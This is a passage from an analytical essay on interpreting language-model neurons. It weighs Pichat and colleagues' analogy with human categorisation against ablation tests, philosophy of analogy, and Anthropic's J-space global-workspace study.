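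Most evidence about meaning comes from experiments on individual facts. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues reported that suppressing a few neurons in BERT, chosen for their influence on a particular fact, clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. Suppressing neurons chosen for high activation had hardly any effect. In its circuit-tracing work, Anthropic replaced Texas features with California ones, which also targeted a single item rather than a category such as weapons or drinks.

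*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) compares removing one unit with removing everything that carries the same information. It studies a model with units built to perform fuzzy-logic operations, including one that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Removing this unit's contribution changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats, equivalent to a change of about 0.1 per cent in the probability of the correct token.

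The study then removed the whole direction along which the model represents the distinction. If $\mathbf{d}$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, this means replacing a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

which also removes whatever other units contribute along $\mathbf{d}$. The damage was 148 times that of removing a random direction, and it was about 1.6 times as great at function words as elsewhere. The information therefore matters even though the unit is dispensable, and the unit's response is a sign that the model is using it.

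### A test for one of the group's categories

Pichat and colleagues use OpenAI data from an intact model. These data can show what a neuron responds to, but not what the model would do without that neuron.

An ablation could test this for neuron 121 in layer 1, whose category the group labels "unverified assertions" and whose core tokens include "allegedly" and "claim". One would take several hundred occurrences of its core tokens in new text and match each with a token that is about as common, is the same part of speech, and is followed by a token about as hard to predict. One would then remove the neuron and measure the change in loss on the token that follows each of these, because the model has already predicted "allegedly" by the time the neuron responds to it.

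The comparison is hard to choose. A neuron that is silent at the matched tokens can hardly affect what follows them, so removing it will almost inevitably do more damage after the core tokens. Removing random neurons will also do little damage after the core tokens, because most of them are nearly silent there. The invented figures below show why one more control is necessary.

| Intervention | Rise in loss after core tokens | Rise in loss after matched tokens |
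|---|---|---|
| Remove neuron 121 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Remove a random neuron from layer 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Make a random change as large as removing neuron 121 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

The third row shows that almost any disturbance of that size at those tokens would have done the same damage, so the first two rows support the category less strongly than they appear to. The neuron's own contribution would matter only if removing it did clearly more harm than the random change. The experiment would also need to record how far the model's predictions moved in either direction, because removing a neuron that helps in some sentences and hurts in others could leave the average loss unchanged.

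A double dissociation between two neurons would add little evidence, for the same reason. Neuron 1, in the same layer as neuron 121, responds to words such as "goalkeeper" and "relegation". Removing it would harm predictions after football words, and removing neuron 121 would harm them after words about accusations, simply because the two are active at different tokens.

A better test would predict which words removing a neuron affects. If neuron 121 signals that a statement is unverified, removing it should make continuations such as "denied" or "without evidence" less likely after "allegedly", but mostly not affect equally common continuations unrelated to doubt. Pichat and colleagues call some neurons anticipatory. Removing one that responds when "from" is likely to come next should make "from" less likely.

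If removing neuron 121 had no effect, one would have to check for redundancy and compensation. To check for redundancy, one could remove it together with the neurons whose core tokens are most like its own, and compare the result with removing the same number of random neurons. To check for compensation, one could hold the contributions of all later layers at their original values. If removing the neuron then raised the loss by 0.05, but by only 0.01 when the later layers could respond, those layers would have offset four fifths of the increase. If the words of doubt still changed no more in these checks than after a random disturbance, the neuron would have failed the test, however well its core tokens fit the label.

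## Whether the analogy with human categorisation explains anything

Even if better experiments repaired the statistical weaknesses in the group's studies, calling a neuron's tokens a category might add nothing to what the arithmetic already shows. Pichat and colleagues make their case for the comparison most clearly in the November 2024 study. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To explain a network is to describe its activity in terms that people understand.
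2. A network works by sorting its inputs. Each neuron responds strongly to some tokens and weakly or not at all to others.
3. Categorisation is the human concept for sorting, and psychologists have studied it closely.
4. The psychology of categorisation is therefore the right guide to what neurons do.

The first premise is reasonable, but it doesn't require concepts from psychology. People also understand filters, scales and votes, and a neuron that adds up weighted inputs resembles a committee with unequal votes at least as much as it resembles a person sorting animals. The second premise is true of any device that responds to some things more than others, including a coin-sorting machine, and nobody uses prototype theory to study those devices. So the premises support only the weaker conclusion that psychology is one possible guide. This is closer to what the group means by "heuristic".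 A heuristic has to lead to discoveries, even though it needs no proof in advance.

### Positive, negative and neutral analogies

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse examined comparisons such as the one between a gas and a box of billiard balls. Gas molecules move and collide as the balls do, which is the positive analogy. Unlike the balls, they have no colour, which is part of the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties not yet known to be shared or not shared. Hesse thought the neutral analogy made a comparison useful because it suggests predictions. The table sorts the group's borrowed concepts in the same way.

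| Borrowed concept | Positive analogy | Negative analogy | Neutral analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Neurons and people both respond to items in degrees | Activations have no common scale across neurons | Does the rest of the network use activation as a degree of membership? |
| Similarity | The most strongly activating tokens are slightly more alike | Cosines are fixed and symmetrical, while people's comparisons can be neither | Does likeness rise more than it would with shuffled weights? |
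| Prototype | A high-scoring token tends to resemble other members | The highest scorer can be rare and far from the average | Does any neuron's activation follow human typicality ratings? |
| Priming | Earlier activity raises later activity | A single token passes through successive stages, with no second stimulus | Do related earlier words raise a neuron's activation? |
| Selective attention | Some inputs count for more than others | A neuron's weights don't change with the task and have no fixed total | Do attention heads change which inputs count, as instructions do for people? |
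| Concept-in-action | Both guide performance without a stated definition | A neuron has no goal of its own | Does a neuron's effect on the next token fit its supposed category? |

Most of the group's experiments concern the second column, and much of that column follows from the formula for a weighted sum. The last column is mostly untested, though Pichat and colleagues have raised at least one question that belongs there. They noticed that likeness rises more steeply towards the top of the ranking in layer 1 than in layer 0, and asked whether the rise gets even steeper in deeper layers. OpenAI's data cover the other 46 layers, so the question should be easy to answer.

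Hesse also thought that a good analogy carries over the relations between properties as well as the properties themselves. In her comparison of sound with light, echoes correspond to reflections, loudness to brightness and pitch to colour. This is useful because the properties of sound depend on one another in known ways, so physicists could ask whether those of light do too. In human categories, the members that share most with the others are also easier to learn, quicker to identify and more typical. The group has borrowed the terms but hardly any of these connections.

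If neurons' categories resemble human ones, the tokens that end up at the top of a neuron's ranking should be the ones that reached a high rank earliest in training. This prediction would be a good test of the analogy because it doesn't follow from the formula for a weighted sum. EleutherAI, a research organisation, has published copies of its Pythia models from many stages of training, so researchers could check the prediction, as long as they compared tokens of similar frequency.

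### New names for weights and sums

An obvious complaint is that the programme renames arithmetic. In his first essay, Pichat calls a weight an "epistemological selector", the product of a weight and an input an "epistemological residue", and the sum of these products an "epistemological fusion". The later terms "priming", "attention" and "phasing" also come from the neuron's formula, and Pichat and colleagues also call them the x-effect, the w-effect and the Σ-effect, after its parts. Replacing all these terms with the symbols would lose no predictions.

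The best reply is that a description in new terms can be explanatory even if it adds no new facts about the parts. The vision scientist David Marr used the example of a cash register. Someone who knows the position of every wheel may still not know that the machine adds, or why a shop needs addition. Once we know it adds, we can predict the total without looking at the wheels. By the same standard, "category" would be a useful word if it let us predict a neuron's activation without looking up its weights. For example, the description "words for alcoholic drinks" predicts a response to "mezcal". OpenAI tested descriptions this way, and for most neurons they predicted activations poorly.

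In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat and colleagues do derive a more specific prediction. If a neuron's category is built from sub-categories, the tokens that activate it most strongly should be close to several of these at once. For each main precursor of a layer 1 neuron, they treated the tokens the two neurons share as one sub-category, and measured a token's closeness to a sub-category as its average cosine similarity with the tokens in it. In the 614 neurons with enough shared tokens, closeness averaged 0.427 for the ten core tokens with the highest activation and 0.399 for the ten with the lowest. The difference was in the predicted direction in 78 per cent of neurons and statistically significant in 23 per cent.

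This prediction could have failed, so it is more than a change of vocabulary. But strongly activating tokens are somewhat more alike in general, and the measure may also inflate their closeness, because a token that belongs to one of the sets has a cosine of 1 with itself. In a set of six, if a token's cosine with the other five averages 0.54, including itself raises the average to 0.62. Over three sets, that adds about 0.026 to the token's closeness, nearly the whole observed difference of 0.027. The effect would be smaller if the sets were larger, or if low-ranking tokens belonged to them as often as strongly activating ones. Leaving each token out of its own average would show whether this effect explains the difference.

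One way to judge a method is to try it on a machine people already understand. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, while it ran three video games, and analysed its 3,510 transistors with methods from neuroscience. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose removal stopped only one of the games from starting. These transistors carry out simple operations that happened to matter for that game, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

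Jonas and Kording also plotted how often transistors switched against the brightness of the last pixel displayed. Some transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, although none of them has the function of representing brightness. A neuron's list of core tokens is the same kind of evidence, because it also records which inputs go with a strong response.

One can object that engineers designed the chip, whereas training shaped the neurons, and that a video game is an unnatural way to divide up what a chip does. Tracr, a tool that Google DeepMind published in 2023, allows a closer comparison. It converts a written program into the weights of a transformer, so the purpose of every part is known. If the group's analysis could recover those purposes from core tokens and connection weights, we would have more reason to trust it on GPT-2 XL.

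### Human words and human standards

Pichat and colleagues warn against anthropomorphism, but *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* describes a neuron as a "synthetic cognitive agent of conceptualization" whose purpose is to select certain tokens attentively. A neuron has a purpose only in the sense that training kept the weights that reduced the model's errors.

Describing computers with human words, such as "memory", is harmless unless the words lead people to conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. This happens in the same paper when Pichat and colleagues review studies in which language models' vectors help to predict human brain activity. They conclude that the models "replicate the neural structuring of meaning", and that this supports a strong analogy between how people and networks form concepts.

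The cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin criticise this kind of inference in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). If a model and a brain work in the same way, one should be able to predict the other. But concluding that they work in the same way because one predicts the other is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. A sundial and a quartz watch give the same time, but opening the watch won't show how a sundial works. We can validly infer a difference in mechanism from a failed prediction.

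A match can still be evidence without being proof. How strong it is depends on how likely the match would be if the mechanisms were different. If $S$ means that the mechanisms are the same and $M$ that researchers observe a match, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(\text{not } S \mid M)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(M \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Suppose we start with a 20 per cent probability that the mechanisms are the same, and that a match would then be 90 per cent likely. Observing a match would raise that probability to 69 per cent if a match were 10 per cent likely with different mechanisms, but only to 22 per cent if it were 80 per cent likely. Language models learn from text that people wrote about the world, so a broad match in meaning is likely whatever the mechanism. The studies of brain activity therefore support the analogy only weakly.

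The opposite mistake is to hold a network to human standards where they don't apply. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of this in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2025). First, researchers may conclude that a model lacks an ability when something incidental kept it from showing that ability. Cacioli's test of whether numbers have one digit or two may be an example, since one model mostly chose answers by their position in the list. Second, researchers may dismiss a model's success only because its method is unlike ours.

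This second warning gives the group some support, since it means a neuron's category can be real without looking human. But Millière and Rathkopf are discussing abilities, which a model demonstrates by performing a task well, and they want researchers to combine such tests with studies of the mechanism. A model that gets sums right by an unfamiliar strategy is still doing arithmetic. The group has no such measure of success for a single neuron, so its data can't distinguish an unfamiliar way of categorising from something that isn't categorising.

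### Detecting members and having a concept

The experiments by Pichat and colleagues cover only how things are sorted into categories, but people also use categories in other ways. In their first experimental paper, the group lists several, including inference, prediction, reasoning, memory and the transfer of properties from one thing to another. For example, someone who learns that whales are mammals can infer that they feed their young on milk. Sorting things reliably doesn't require having a concept of them. The philosopher Robert Brandom illustrates this with a parrot that has learned to say "red" when it sees something red. The parrot may sort objects as reliably as a person, but the person also knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green.

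A good reply is that nobody expects a single brain cell to do all this, so it would be unfair to expect it of a single neuron in a network. The neuron might detect the category while later layers draw the inferences. One could test this by changing a neuron's activation and checking whether several related conclusions change together. However, this reply attributes the concept to the network, or to a large part of it, whereas the group attributes "thought categories" to single neurons.

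The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has a more general objection that also applies to whole language models. He compares learning meanings from text alone to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown words. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he argues that a system needs a robot's ability to sense and act on things before its words can refer to them. If he is right, neuron 113 could at most have a category of words for drinks, not of drinks themselves.

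The group could accept this, since it defines a category's members as tokens. But then findings about human categories are less relevant than they seem. Rosch and Mervis's students were thinking about chairs and fruit when they read the words for them, and wouldn't have thought to count "vanilla" and "Vanilla" as two members, as they are in the list for neuron 113. How much can be learned from text alone is still an open question. Models' answers are close to people's for properties that don't depend on the senses or movement, so it seems a reader could learn more from Harnad's dictionary than one might expect.

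### "Alien" categories

The group calls mixtures such as neuron 113's drinks, sweets and European places "alien" categories. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that some neurons might represent natural ways of dividing up the world that people haven't discovered yet. This is possible, since whales, bats and mice must once have seemed an odd group, until people learned enough about how animals reproduce and breathe.

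Pichat and colleagues use the analogy even to explain results that don't fit it. They argue that the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly look alike to people because the model has to write sentences that make sense to people. They also argue that neurons' categories are efficient partly because they differ from human ones. Their theory therefore fits a neuron whether or not its strongest tokens look alike to people.

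Pichat and colleagues reply that critics are the ones applying a human standard. When people call a neuron polysemic (the group's word for polysemantic), they mean that its tokens have different meanings *for people*. The group points out that abstraction normally brings together things that were previously separate. They compare us with the inhabitants of Flatland, the two-dimensional world of Edwin Abbott's novel. When a sphere passes through Flatland, its inhabitants see only a circle that grows and then shrinks, and they don't realise they are seeing slices of one object.

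The reply is right about the label, but the superposition hypothesis doesn't depend on the label. Researchers could test whether the network separates a neuron's groups of tokens without first deciding whether drinks and countries belong together. If later layers treat "whiskey" and "Finland" differently wherever neuron 113 responds to them, and nothing depends on what the two share, the network doesn't use the neuron's category. If later layers produce the same effect for both, the network does use them as one category, even if the grouping seems strange to us.

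The Flatland comparison also suggests a test for alien categories. A sphere explains why the circle appears, grows, shrinks and vanishes in that order, so a Flatlander who worked out its shape could predict the next slice. Similarly, someone who proposes an alien category should be able to use half of a neuron's core tokens to predict the other half. Random guesses from GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would be right about once in a thousand tries. A proposed rule would have to do much better than that, and also better than choosing the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the known half. The rule might be that the core tokens all make the same words more likely to come next. For example, if drinks, sweets and countries all made words about exports more likely, the mixture would make sense as a cue for those words, and the neuron's outgoing weights should favour them.

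Pichat and colleagues also try to avoid the conflict by saying that their account and superposition are compatible, like the descriptions of light as particles and as waves, each of which suits a different method of observation. But in physics, a single theory specifies when each description applies and predicts the result of every measurement. No such theory connects the two accounts of neurons, and they differ on whether the mixture in a neuron has a common core that the network uses, which can be measured.

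### Construction and discovery

Pichat concludes that networks construct their categories rather than discover them, because the categories depend on how engineers build and train the network. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A map depends on the surveyor's instruments and the choice of projection, and it can still show the coast in the right or wrong place. The formula for a neuron doesn't help decide the question either, because it is the same whether the weights are random or the neuron detects something real.

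A defender could say that, even in Varela's constructivism, the world limits which categories will work. Pichat himself writes of a "mutual shaping" between the network and the world, in which useful regularities emerge through the network's activity. This reading is more plausible, but it is hard to distinguish from a moderate realism on which text contains real patterns and each network learns those that are useful for its task.

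Comparing the representations of different networks could help to separate the views. If categories depended mainly on how engineers built a network, networks of different designs should represent the same things differently. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues argue that their representations are instead becoming more alike. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, and checked whether an item had the same nearest neighbours in both. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those in the vision models. They suggest that models are converging on a shared representation of the reality behind both pictures and words.

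The match is far from complete. The highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, so if each item has ten neighbours, two models share fewer than two of them on average. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. Convergence also has explanations other than realism. People chose what to photograph and what to write in the captions, so both kinds of model learn from data that already reflects how people divide up the world. Networks may also agree only on the easiest features to learn, as Lampinen and colleagues noted.

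The evidence on single neurons favours Pichat, since few neurons in one GPT-2 model have a counterpart in another. Both findings could be true, because networks can arrange words in roughly the same way in the space as a whole while their individual neurons respond to different directions in it. Chance in training would then largely determine which tokens a particular neuron groups together, while the overall arrangement would depend much more on the training text.

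Constructivism is also in tension with the first premise of the group's argument, which requires an explanation in terms that people understand. If networks construct categories that no human word fits, those categories will be difficult at best to describe in human terms. The group can answer that people are familiar with the notion of a category, and can understand that a neuron has one without knowing which. That would explain the kind of thing neurons do without explaining what any particular neuron does.

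### A workspace borrowed from neuroscience

Borrowing from cognitive science can produce predictions that are easier to refute. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a study that uses the idea of a global workspace. According to this theory of consciousness, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all these processes, so that we can report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, commented at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

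Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something with the same functions in Claude, Anthropic's language model. They began with a technique they call the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model will later write, averaged over many texts. In simplified notation, if $\mathbf{h}^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$ and $y_t$ is the score that the model gives to token $t$ in its output, the lens assigns the token a direction

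$$\mathbf{v}_t^{\,l} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial \mathbf{h}^l}\right]$$

Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, so the researchers define the "J-space" as the set of vectors that can be made by adding together a small number of them with positive weights. They identify a representation by its effect on the model's output, whereas Pichat's group identifies a neuron's category by the inputs that activate it.

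Global workspace theory implies that the contents of the workspace should have certain properties. The table lists five of them, with the tests and results as Anthropic and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (in *No Space Like J-Space*) describe them.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report the contents | Insert a concept inside or outside the J-space | The model could report concepts inside it, but mostly not those outside |
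| The model can call up a concept on request | Ask it to keep an unrelated concept in mind during a task | The concept appeared in the J-space |
| The contents carry the steps of silent reasoning | Swap an intermediate concept, such as "spider" in a question about its legs | The answer changed, but changes outside the J-space usually had no effect |
| One concept serves many uses | Replace "France" with "China" | The capital, language, continent and currency all changed |
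| Routine processing doesn't need the workspace | Remove the J-space | The model stayed fluent, but its internal reasoning suffered, as did tasks such as translation |

Several of these tests could easily have failed. Removing the J-space might have made the model incoherent or had no effect, and the swap from France to China might have changed the capital but not the currency. The researchers also changed the model's activity instead of relying on correlations. The swap is close to a good test of concepts, because it checks whether the model draws several inferences from the same representation. Nobody has done the equivalent with a neuron that Pichat's group has labelled.

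In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel describes J-space as an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness and objects to the focus on representations that the model can put into words. The first row of the table shows why that focus is a concern. The lens selects directions that affect what the model writes, so it's hardly surprising that the model can report what researchers insert along them. The objection is weaker for the other rows. A direction chosen for its effect on the word "France" doesn't have to change the answer to a question about currency, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the model will stay fluent without its J-space.

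Hoel also doubts that the paper will go through peer review. He warns that experiments on language models are difficult to control, and that what Anthropic had earlier called "introspection" may have a less human explanation. The invited commentary provides some outside scrutiny but isn't an independent review. Dehaene and Naccache explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while the study was still changing, partly in response to their queries. That probably improved the experiments, but they were also judging a study inspired by their own theory. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) includes a small reproduction on an open model, which is useful because outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights. It concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

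In Dehaene's theory, brain areas keep information in the workspace by exchanging signals back and forth, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once, in one direction. This difference is part of the negative analogy, while the capacity of the workspace belongs to the neutral analogy. Mowshowitz reports that the J-space typically holds about 25 concepts at a time, and that Dehaene puts the effective number nearer six because many of them overlap. Psychologists often estimate that people can keep about four items in mind, which is much closer to Dehaene's figure. Which figure to use depends on when two overlapping directions count as one concept, and researchers would have to decide that before making the comparison.
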